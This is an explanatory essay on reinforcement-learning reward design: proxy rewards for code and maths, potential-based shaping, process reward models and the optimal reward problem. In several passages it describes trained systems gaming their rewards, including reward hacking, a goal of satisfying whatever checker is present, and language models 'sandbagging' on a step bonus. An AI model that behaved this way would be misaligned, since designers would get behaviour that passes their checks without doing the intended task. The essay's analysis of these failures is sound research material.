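# Should learned objectives favor what is easy to optimize over what is intended?

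## What makes an objective easy to optimize, and how it can differ from the one intended

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, a program or person scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. That score is the training reward. The intended objective is what the designer wants the system to achieve, whether or not anyone can write it down. It often makes a poor training reward because it is too expensive to measure or because an untrained system almost never achieves it, so designers train on something easier. Sometimes this only speeds up training, but it can also teach the system the wrong thing. Researchers disagree about when the substitution is legitimate.

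In a simple case, a language model writes a program to solve a problem, and an automatic checker runs it on a set of tests. The designer wants a correct program, so the obvious reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Together AI rewarded its coding agent DeepSWE-Preview this way, giving a positive reward only when a project's whole test suite passed. On a hard problem, though, all of a model's attempts may fail and earn the same zero.

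The temptation is to reward progress instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, define the two options side by side. If a problem has K tests, and sₖ is 1 when the program passes test k and 0 when it fails, then

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

binary reward = 1 if the pass rate equals 1, and 0 otherwise.

A program that passes nine tests out of ten earns 0.9 under the pass-rate reward and nothing under the binary one. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a more generous scheme. It gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program also runs without crashing, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, so a program that prints "hello" earns 0.6 on every problem. It then adds up to 0.4 in proportion to the tests the program passes.

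### The basic terms

The standard vocabulary of reinforcement learning comes from games and robotics, but it carries over to language models with little change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the correspondence. A state is the situation in which the learner chooses, such as a chess position or, for a language model, the prompt plus the text so far. An action is one choice, such as a chess move or the next token (a word or piece of a word). A policy is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state, so a language model is a policy. An episode is one complete run, such as a game or an answer.

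The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and the same reward at the fiftieth step adds less than 0.006. For language models, designers usually set γ to 1 and give a single reward at the end, so the return equals that reward.

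An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. In a maze that gives a reward of 1 at the exit, with a discount factor γ below 1, it takes the shortest route. Changing the reward can change which policy is optimal, or it can keep the same optimal policy and reorder the others. Suppose policy A always writes programs that pass nine tests out of ten, while policy B writes a perfect program half of the time and one that passes no tests the other half. A reward equal to the fraction of tests passed ranks A higher, with an average of 0.9 against 0.5, while a binary reward for passing every test ranks B higher, with 0.5 against 0. A policy that always passes every test is optimal under both. So the choice between these rewards wouldn't affect the result for a learner that reaches an optimal policy, but it could well matter for one that never does.

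Policy gradient methods train the policy directly, by raising the probability of outputs with above-average reward and lowering the probability of the rest. In one common version, which Li and colleagues use, the model makes sixteen attempts at a problem. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the sixteen attempts earn the binary reward, the average is 0.125, each success has an advantage of about +2.6, and each failure has one of about −0.4. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

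The pass-rate reward fills this gap. Four failed programs that pass zero, two, six and eight tests out of ten get an average reward of 0.4, and training now favors the two above that average. But those two may not be closer to a correct program. The one that passes eight tests may use a brute-force method that can never pass the other two, while the one that passes none may need only a single character changed.

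Many objectives have no tests. To train a model to write helpful answers, developers commonly ask people or other AI systems which of two answers is better, then fit a reward model to those judgments. In the usual formulation, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is about 73%. The reward model can then score answers that no one has judged.

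A proxy reward is a training reward that stands in for the intended objective and differs from it somewhere. Examples include a reward model's output and the test pass rate. Even "all tests pass" is strictly a proxy, since tests cover only some inputs. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) also notes that a program can do what it should and still have security flaws. Experimenters therefore choose one reward as the ground truth reward, which they treat as the intended objective and use for scoring. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses full correctness as the ground truth for code, so choosing how to give partial credit means choosing among proxies.

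An objective can be described apart from any reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes a goal as a preference ordering over histories, which are whole sequences of observations and actions, and examines the conditions under which some reward can represent that ordering. It separately treats the case where the preferences belong to a designer and a different agent does the learning, which is the usual case in practice.

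### Three meanings of "easy"

People who call a reward easy often mean that measuring it takes little work or computing time. Running the tests of a large software project takes computing time and a working copy of the project's environment. *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to fix reported bugs without running those tests. The reward was the textual similarity, from 0 to 1, between the model's patch (its proposed change to the code) and the patch that human developers had accepted. A badly formatted answer earned −1. Masud and colleagues regard execution as the most faithful reward wherever code can run. In code completion, however, the target is often a fragment that can't run, so they recommend comparing the model's output with reference code there.

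Cost isn't the only obstacle to measurement. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) gives the example of driving, which has no perfect definition. Everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers can at least reward a car for avoiding accidents. (A car that never leaves the garage would earn full marks.)

"Easy" can also mean that the reward comes often enough for the learner to find success and work out what caused it. A sparse reward arrives only on success, while a dense one arrives at many steps. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) defines reward density as the share of possible transitions between states that give more than the base reward, which is typically zero. A task has sparse rewards when that share is above zero but far below one. If a car is rewarded only at the end of a trip without accidents, it has to complete such a trip before it learns anything, and even then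 the reward doesn't show which turns were good and which were lucky. But *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* points out that sparsity alone is a poor guide to difficulty. A small room with one rewarded exit has a sparse reward, yet a learner wandering at random will soon find the exit.

Under the third meaning, an objective is easy to optimize if its reward gives a usable gradient at the learner's current ability, so ease depends on the learner as well as the reward. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, a group of sixteen attempts contains at least one success about 81% of the time. If it solves the problem on one attempt in a thousand, that figure is below 2%. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes both situations for models that solve puzzles by generating video. A success-only reward was informative for mazes, which the starting model already solved fairly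 often, but gave little useful signal for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which the starting model almost never solved. The relevant property is reward variance, which is how much the reward differs among the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

A reward can have some of these properties and lack others, so showing that it is "easier" in one sense doesn't show that it is easier in the rest. Suppose Wei and colleagues had rewarded only an exact match with the developers' patch. That reward would have been just as easy to compute, but success would be very rare, because two correct patches seldom agree character for character. When human annotators mark every step of a mathematical solution, the feedback is frequent but expensive. Even a reward that is both dense and easy to compute can fail to help at all. If a model's programs always run and print something but never pass a test, every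 attempt earns exactly 0.6 under the *SecureCodeRL* scheme, so no attempt is above average and the model has nothing to learn from.

### Three places where an objective can bend toward ease

The replacement of an intended objective with an easier one is most visible when a person writes the reward. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines reward design as an expert replacing the original, often sparse reward with a new one to simplify and speed up learning. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that experts typically find the new reward by trial and error, looking for one that improves the true measure of performance and also lets the algorithm learn faster. This process may have faults, but a person chose the new reward, and others can read it and object to it.

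A reward model's proxy comes from training rather than from a designer, and training picks up whatever features of the answers predict the judgments in the data. Suppose raters reward completeness, and the more complete answers in the data are nearly always longer. Length then predicts the ratings almost as well as completeness does, and a model can compute it far more easily. The reward model may therefore measure length when the designer wanted it to measure completeness, and the data give little sign of which it measures.

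The mismatch can also arise in the goal the trained system learns. Suppose the reward was right on every training problem, so every program that passed the tests did what the user needed. "Write what the user needs" and "satisfy whatever checker is present" would then earn identical rewards throughout training. A system that had learned the second goal would look faultless until it was given a weak checker. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Auditing the reward wouldn't reveal the problem, because the reward contains no error.

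### Four views on replacing the objective

The strictest view allows only changes that provably keep the best behavior the same. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave this view a mathematical basis in 1999 with *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They showed that a designer can assign a score to each state and reward increases in that score without changing which policy is optimal. This technique is called potential-based shaping. Other additions to the reward may change the optimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

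Other researchers would choose whichever reward makes the learner perform best on the intended objective. Real learners have limited computation, memory, data or exploration, and may never reach the optimal policy. A reward whose optimum differs from the intended one could therefore still lead to better results than rewarding the intended objective directly. On this view, the pass-rate reward should be judged by how many fully correct programs the model writes after training.

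Another option is to simplify the tasks and leave the objective unchanged. A curriculum, which is a schedule of training tasks, might start a coding model on problems it already solves occasionally and move to harder ones as it improves. Throughout training, the reward is for fully correct programs.

Finally, some researchers distrust easy proxies in general. Yang and colleagues reason that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit, and that sparse rewards give it less to exploit. The risk is reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while performance on the intended objective falls. People who take this risk seriously will often accept slower training to avoid it.

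Someone can hold more than one of these positions, for instance by favoring a curriculum and also adding potential-based shaping. Where the positions conflict, the disagreement is largely about three questions of fact.

One question is how far a proxy diverges from the intended objective as training optimizes it harder. Choosing rewards by their results looks reasonable if the two stay close, or if designers can detect the divergence in time to stop. If the two diverge quickly and without designers noticing, distrusting the proxy looks wiser. Choosing by results also requires measuring the intended objective at least occasionally, and for many tasks designers used a proxy because they had no such measure.

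Identifiability matters most for reward models. It describes how far unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward. Some ambiguity is harmless, because changes such as doubling every reward don't alter the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) so compares the ambiguity a data source leaves with the ambiguity that is harmless for a particular use. If the data leave too much, collecting more of the same kind won't distinguish the intended objective from an easier one.

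The remaining question is whether trained systems adopt easier goals than the intended one even when the reward is right. If they often do, the strict rule about rewards and the policy of changing only the tasks both fall short, because they protect the reward without guaranteeing what the system learns from it. Task designers might be better placed to respond, since they decide which situations appear in training, and so whether the two goals ever call for different behavior there.

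## Changing the reward only in ways that keep the best behavior the same

The case for the strict view is strongest when a designer can't tell which hints are good. Adding a wrong hint to the reward normally risks teaching the wrong behavior. Potential-based shaping removes that risk because it doesn't change how policies rank, including which one is best. The designer can add as many hints as they like without first working out what behavior they would encourage, though bad hints can still waste training time.

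A small example shows what can go wrong without this restriction. A corridor has four states, numbered 0 to 3. The learner starts at 0 and moves one state forward or back at each step. The episode ends at state 3, and arriving there pays 1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal has a return of 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for every forward step, to help the learner find the goal. Walking straight there is worth

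0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × (0.5 + 1) = 2.17

But a learner that shuttles between states 0 and 1 forever collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.81² × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.81) = 2.63

So shuttling endlessly gives a higher return than reaching the goal. The best policy walks to state 2 and then shuttles between states 2 and 1, for a return of 2.87. A learner that optimizes this reward better is therefore less likely to reach the goal.

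Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, where an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant target. They rewarded the agent for riding toward the target but didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, earning reward on the part of each lap that headed toward the target.

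### The shaping theorem

The remedy in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* is to make the learner pay for going back. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be any guess at how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the original reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the four corridor states have potentials 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0. The shaping rewards are then:

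| Move | Shaping reward |
| --- | --- |
| 0 → 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 |
| 1 → 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22 |
| 2 → 3 (goal) | 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.80 |
| 1 → 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.50 |
| 2 → 1 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35 |

Walking straight to the goal gains 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.22 − 0.81 × 0.80 = 0 from shaping. A round trip from 0 to 1 and back gains 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.50 = 0. Shaping adds a total of 0 to every route from the start, so the direct route is worth 0.81 again and endless shuttling is worth 0. On the direct route, the learner still gets extra reward for its first two steps, and a penalty on the last step cancels it after discounting.

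The proof that this always works is short. Along any path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})]

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the term for every later state except the last. They all cancel, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, the designer removes this term by setting the final state's potential to zero. Either way, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the learner started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from that start by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This also holds when the environment is random, because the terms cancel on every path and therefore on average.

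The differences between returns also stay the same, so a policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return falls 0.05 short of the best original return. This makes the theorem useful for real learners, which usually stop below the optimum. The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result back to work by Porteus in 1975, long before reinforcement learning researchers used it.

### What the necessity half rules out

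The theorem also has a converse, which people sometimes read as a ban on every other kind of bonus. Its actual content is narrower. Take any added reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and that no choice of potential can reproduce. Then there is some environment, with some original reward, in which no policy that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it. In the words of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, other transformations "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is also safe, as one would expect.)

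So the converse guarantees only that a bonus that isn't a potential difference will change the best behavior in some environment, which may not be the designer's own. If the corridor were one-way, so that the learner could only wait or advance, the flat bonus of 0.5 would do no harm, because the learner could collect it just three times and waiting would only delay the money. The flat bonus still wouldn't be a potential difference, because potential-based shaping would subtract 0.1 × Φ(s) from the reward for each step the learner waited in state s. A designer can therefore use the flat bonus safely if the corridor is known to be one-way, but needs potentials if the layout is unknown.

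It is less clear how much knowledge of the environment is enough to widen the choice of safe additions. The original converse assumes that the environment's dynamics are "complete", but the same course notes point to a 2022 result by Jenner and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions, so knowing a little may not be enough. However, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that every non-trivial environment has safe additions that aren't potential differences of the usual kind. Finding them takes information about which actions are good in that environment, which is what the learner is trying to discover.

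### Where the guarantee breaks

The easiest condition to overlook is that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ and a starting state of zero potential, the shaped returns are γ × 1,000 and 100 + γ × 10. The learner therefore prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, as nearly every practical discount factor does.

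An earlier fix set the shaping reward to zero on the final move, but Grześ shows that this leaves the same problem one step earlier, in differences in potential between the states just before the endings. The potential has to be zero instead, wherever the episode stops. That includes episodes the designer cuts off after a fixed number of steps, where the last state may be an ordinary one. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. When a neural network learns the potentials, the final one isn't automatically zero, so the designer has to set it to zero.

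Potentials can also change during training, for example as the learner's own estimates improve. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the cancellation survives if each move uses the potential in force on arrival and the one in force on departure:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The arrival term of one move then matches the departure term of the next. But many modern learners store past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of adaptive reward methods, Bahrpeyma (2026) points out that the match fails if the software updates only the arrival terms of stored moves. Suppose the potential of corridor state 2 later rises from 0.8 to 2. A stored move into state 2 would now add credit for a potential of 2, while the stored move out of it would still subtract only 0.8. The learner would keep an unearned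 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Updating both terms avoids this, but the reward then keeps changing. Bahrpeyma also cautions that when potentials depend on the learner's internal state, such as its current value estimates, the guarantee may hold only for an enlarged problem that includes that state, and not necessarily for the original task.

Shaping can change which action looks best when potentials depend on actions as well as states. Suppose a designer wants to encourage turning right at a junction, and so gives the pair (junction, right) its own potential. Shaping lowers each action's value by that action's potential, so actions in the same state can be lowered by different amounts. If left and right are worth 0.8 and 1.0 under the original objective, and their potentials are 0 and 0.5, their shaped values are 0.8 and 0.5, and the learner turns left. The designer can fix this by adding each action's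 potential back when the learner chooses, so that it acts on the original objective even though shaping still affects the values it estimates.

### Advice that isn't a potential

People often find it easier to say "go right here" than to assign a number to every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into potentials. The learner treats the negative of the advice as a second reward and learns the long-term value Φ(s, a) of each action under it. It uses Φ to shape the original reward while Φ is still changing. They argued that starting Φ at zero would keep the optimal policy the same without any correction.

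*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this argument fails because shaping offsets the value of each action by the current potential, while the original proof used the initial one. Also, once Φ has settled, the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. The learner then again receives the raw advice as a bonus, which in the corridor would be the flat 0.5 per forward step.

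They tested this in a two-by-two grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and the advice gave 1 for moves away from the goal. The agent using the 2015 scheme never settled on the best route, even when they made it explore more. Adding the current potential back at each choice fixed the policy, but with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. Good advice drives the potentials steadily downward as the agent learns them, so the latest potential is lower than the ones that shaped earlier rewards. Adding it back then penalizes the actions that the advice recommends.

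Behboudian and colleagues' own solution leaves the reward alone and fades the advice out. The agent learns the value Q(s, a) of each action from the original reward, and separately learns the long-term value H(s, a) of following the advice. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξH(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on only the original reward matters. The agent found the best route in the small grid despite the bad advice. With good advice it learned faster than an unadvised agent in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task that involves balancing a pole on a cart.

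The result depends somewhat on C, which sets how long the advice lasts. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues set C to 50 for good advice and 5 for bad advice, knowing which was which. Someone who doesn't know the quality of their advice has to guess C. Advice that fades too early helps little, and bad advice that fades too late may leave the agent too little training to unlearn it.

Requiring invariance also has a drawback on harder tasks. Forbes and colleagues tried three invariant methods, including this one, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent almost never finds reward by chance. Agents are usually given an exploration bonus for reaching unfamiliar scenes. This bonus can distort behavior, and agents playing this game have learned to seek out danger because risky situations look novel. Yet none of the invariant versions outperformed the plain bonus. Forbes and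 colleagues then built a method that did, which changes the bonus only when, by the agent's own estimates, it would alter which action is best. The ideal version of this method uses exact values, but a real agent has only estimates of them, so the guarantee is weaker in practice than the one for fixed potentials.

### Why invariance doesn't make learning faster

The theorem holds for any potential, including a bad one. If the corridor's potentials were 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the first step forward would earn 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.35. Reaching the goal would still be optimal, but the shaping would penalize an untrained agent for each move toward it. Bahrpeyma distinguishes whether shaping preserves the solution from whether it makes the solution easier to find. Researchers have answered the first question for many constructions, but the second only partly.

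Wiewiora proved in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of action values, shaping with Φ is equivalent to training on the original reward with Φ as the starting estimate of each state's value. This holds as long as the learner's choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. The potential therefore serves as a first guess, which saves the learner time if it is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad.

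Shaping looks less promising for language models. The policy gradient method described earlier scores sixteen attempts at a problem and subtracts the group's average. All sixteen start from the same prompt, so exact shaping changes their total rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the average removes that change. If all sixteen fail, they still tie, and the model still learns nothing. For example, a coding agent might edit a program over several turns, with the share of passing tests as its potential and γ = 1. It might gain 0.6 and then 0.3 as the program improves, then lose 0.9 when it submits a program that still fails one test in ten. The pass-rate reward would have let it keep the 0.9. Shaping can help such an agent only if the training algorithm credits each edit separately.

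*Policy invariance under reward transformations* suggests that the best potential for a state is, in principle, the return an optimal policy would get from it. In the corridor these values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, with 0 at the goal. Every correct move then earns a total reward of 0, and every backward move earns about −0.17 or −0.19, so the learner can recognize a mistake at once. Nobody has these values before solving the task, but an estimate may be good enough. In a grid world where each move succeeds 80% of the time, the paper uses minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

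Even this ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave it to a learner in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the learner's initial value estimates. The learner found good routes quickly when the estimates started at zero, but hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than a correct one, so the learner has to try them all. When the estimates start at −1, the first mediocre action the learner tries looks good by comparison, so it keeps repeating that action.

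Their remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by the constant b/(γ − 1). This adds b to the reward of every move that doesn't end the episode, and a suitable b compensates for badly chosen initial estimates. In theory the shift doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it made learning faster in their experiments. Because terminal states must keep a potential of zero, the shift also changes how attractive ending the episode looks to the learner, which may at first head for any terminal state or avoid them all.

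Müller and Kudenko also describe a limitation of smoothly varying potentials. With positive potentials, a move that raises the potential by less than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. With γ = 0.9, a rise from 0.5 to 0.54 earns 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.5 = −0.014, which slightly penalizes the learner for a small improvement. This effect is local and the theorem still holds, but it works against the purpose of the hint.

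Proofs that hints reduce the experience needed for learning come from slightly outside potential-based shaping. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) starts from an algorithm that adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried and shrinks the bonus as visits accumulate. The designer supplies a rough value Ṽ(s) for each state and a factor β, such that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ(s). The modified algorithm makes the exploration bonus larger where Ṽ is larger and caps its own value estimates at βṼ(s). Because of the cap, it soon stops taking any action whose most optimistic outcome is worse than an available alternative, and it stops visiting any states that it could reach only through that action.

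Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total shortfall from the optimal return over all training episodes. The leading term of their regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states that remain after this pruning, not the number of all states. If the hint eliminates three quarters of the states, this term halves. The bound also improves because βṼ replaces a cruder limit based on episode length.

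Their simulations agree with this account. The hint helped a lot in a maze where the learner started in the middle and everything on one side was irrelevant. It helped much less in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. Estimates off by a factor of up to 1.5 made little difference, but much worse ones slowed learning in mazes with few routes to the goal. Since the bonuses fade with experience, the original reward still determines the final policy. Gupta and colleagues also remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly craft rewards by hand, accepting some bias. A guarantee about the optimum evidently doesn't persuade them to use it, since it doesn't ensure faster learning.

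### Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems face the corridor problem in a new form. A reward for the correct final answer is sparse, so developers also train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Adding up these scores, as reinforcement learning does with any reward, can favor padded solutions and long wrong ones over short correct ones. Suppose a correct solution has five steps and each scores 0.9, for a total of 4.5. Ten further steps that restate the problem, at 0.8 each, raise the total to 12.5. A wrong solution with nine sound steps at 0.9 each and one fatal error at 0.1 totals 8.2. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't solve this, because if typical steps then score below zero, the model can raise its total by stopping early.

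One alternative scores a solution by its worst step. The three solutions above then get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which is the right order. This matches how mathematical arguments work, since one invalid step ruins the conclusion however many valid steps surround it. Standard algorithms add rewards, but a designer can approximate the minimum within a sum by multiplying each step's score rᵢ by the weight

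wᵢ = e^(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−rⱼ/τ)

With τ = 0.1 and scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last step gets nearly all the weight, and the weighted sum is about 0.10. The penalty also applies to the step that contains the error.

The minimum form removes the gain from padding, but it isn't a potential difference and doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Extra steps can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so a single safe remark that solves nothing may score very well. The minimum form also relies on the process reward model to score every step correctly, and a model under training may find text that the reward model consistently overrates. Because of both problems, the final answer still has to be checked.

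Another approach uses potentials to reward how much each step changes a solution's chance of success, instead of the step's quality. Padding then earns nothing because it doesn't change that chance. *SHAPE* (Ai, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to mathematical reasoning. It splits each solution into segments at points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. At each boundary, it makes the model answer immediately several times and uses the share of correct answers as the potential Φ. Because the potential comes from checking answers, *SHAPE* doesn't need a separate model to judge the steps. With eight segments per solution, the procedure increased the resources needed for training by about 17%.

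An earlier method called MRT also estimates potentials this way, but it gives each segment a bonus proportional to R − Φ(s), where R is 1 for a correct final answer and Φ(s) is the potential at the segment's start. Suppose a correct solution has potentials of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at the start of its three segments. The values of R − Φ(s) add up to 0.9. If the second potential were 0.1 instead, they would add up to 1.5, so the model gets a larger bonus for getting lost and recovering. Ai and colleagues call this sandbagging. If the bonus were instead the difference between consecutive potentials, with a solved problem counted as 1, both solutions would earn a total of 0.5.

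To look for sandbagging in training, researchers counted how often the potential fell from one segment to the next. Under MRT the rate fluctuated and spiked late in training, while under SHAPE it declined steadily. This is consistent with the MRT model having learned to exploit the bonus, but unstable training could produce similar spikes.

SHAPE gives segment k the learning signal

A_k = R + α(γ_kΦ(s_{k+1}) − Φ(s_k))

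with α = 0.3. The factor γ_k is close to 1 for a short segment and falls to 0.9 for a long one. A long segment that raises the potential from 0.1 to 0.4 has a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26. One that raises it from 0.6 to 0.9 has only 0.21, although the gain is the same. Long segments therefore cost more when the model is already close to an answer, which encourages it to finish.

Ai and colleagues deliberately break the theorem with this variable factor. A segment earns γ_kΦ on reaching a new state and the next segment subtracts the full Φ, so the terms no longer cancel. They see strict invariance as a drawback here, because the original reward treats a correct answer of 30,000 tokens as no worse than one of 3,000. They instead prove that, as long as α is below 0.5, any correct solution earns more in total than any incorrect one. This weaker property protects against short wrong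 answers but doesn't preserve the ranking of policies. A policy that is right slightly less often but gives shorter correct answers could still earn a higher average reward.

Ai and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of mathematics problems. Compared with training on final answers alone, average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 54.7%, from 55.6% to 59.4% and from 74.4% to 77.5%, while solutions became 23% to 32% shorter. On AIME 2024, a competition set, fixing γ_k at 0.9 kept about three quarters of the accuracy gain but used 13% more tokens than the full method. This suggests that the potentials account for most of the accuracy gain and that varying γ_k mainly shortens the solutions, although the set has only 30 problems. When they let γ_k fall as low as 0.7, the model cut its reasoning short to avoid the penalty and accuracy dropped.

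Ai and colleagues gave up invariance for better results, which already moves toward choosing rewards by how well the learner performs. A stricter designer could keep the factor at 1, set the final potential to zero and accept longer answers. But even exact shaping preserves only the ranking of policies under the original reward. If a coding model's tests miss a security flaw, the best policy before shaping may write programs with that flaw, and it will still be the best afterward.

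## Choosing whichever reward makes the learner perform best

A training reward is usually used both to evaluate behavior and to guide learning. A higher return is supposed to mean a better result for the designer, and the learner changes its behavior in whatever direction raises the reward. Potential-based shaping ties these two roles together because the shaped reward must rank policies exactly as the original does, but a designer can use a separate function for each role.

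Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) concluded in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that an artificial agent's goals should often differ from its designer's, because real agents are limited and a well-chosen reward can make up for a particular limitation.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had stated the problem formally a year earlier. The designer starts with a learner A, whose algorithm is fixed, a set R of candidate rewards, and a range of environments in which the learner should do well. The designer also has an objective F, which gives a score to everything that happens in the learner's lifetime. The optimal reward is then

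r* = the reward r in R that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the history that results when A learns from r in one of these environments, and E is the average over environments and chance. The reward matters only through the behavior it produces, so a reward that looks nothing like F can be the best one.

Suppose a coding model solves 30% of new problems after training on the binary reward and 34% after training on the pass-rate reward. The pass-rate reward is then better for this model, even if the designer has no use for a program that passes only nine tests out of ten. If a stronger model solves 50% with the binary reward and 45% with the pass-rate reward, the binary reward is better for that model. The optimal reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the task.

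If R includes the designer's own objective, the optimal reward by definition does at least as well as that objective, but it may not do better. If a learner always finds the best behavior for whatever reward it gets, no reward can improve on the designer's objective, which already produces the best possible behavior by the designer's standard. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that giving an unbounded agent a reward other than the designer's objective never helps, and that the benefit shrinks as agents become less limited.

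A bounded learner may perform better with a reward that differs from the designer's goal. For example, an agent might plan only two moves ahead when the nearest food is five moves away. A reward for eating is zero on every path it can foresee, so it moves at random. A bonus for visiting places it hasn't seen recently differs between those paths, so the agent searches systematically. The designer doesn't care which places the agent visits, but the bonus may help it find much more food.

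### What the experiments of 2009 and 2010 found

In the 2009 experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score was the number of steps on which it wasn't hungry, and each meal relieved hunger for only one step. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the agent couldn't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it had a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. The agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-term value in each state.

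Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent was hungry most of the time, so the important difference is in the top row, where being thirsty lowers the reward by 0.04 per step. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalized thirst, and performance peaked at this penalty. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but it then ate too little.

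Part of the gain came from making the reward negative and was unrelated to water. A reward that was positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise did very poorly, while one that was slightly negative for being hungry did much better. In a task that never ends, these two rewards rank policies the same way. The negative reward probably did better because the agent's value estimates started near zero, which was high compared with that reward, so the agent explored more.

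The same team also studied an agent that found food in two boxes. The food escaped once a box was fully open, so the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life, so an agent rewarded only for eating could learn nothing about boxes during that time. The best of 54,000 rewards penalized hunger by 0.05 per step, but by only 0.01 when a box was half open, so the agent practiced opening boxes. When food appeared, this agent ate at a nearly constant rate from the start, while the agent with the best food-only reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

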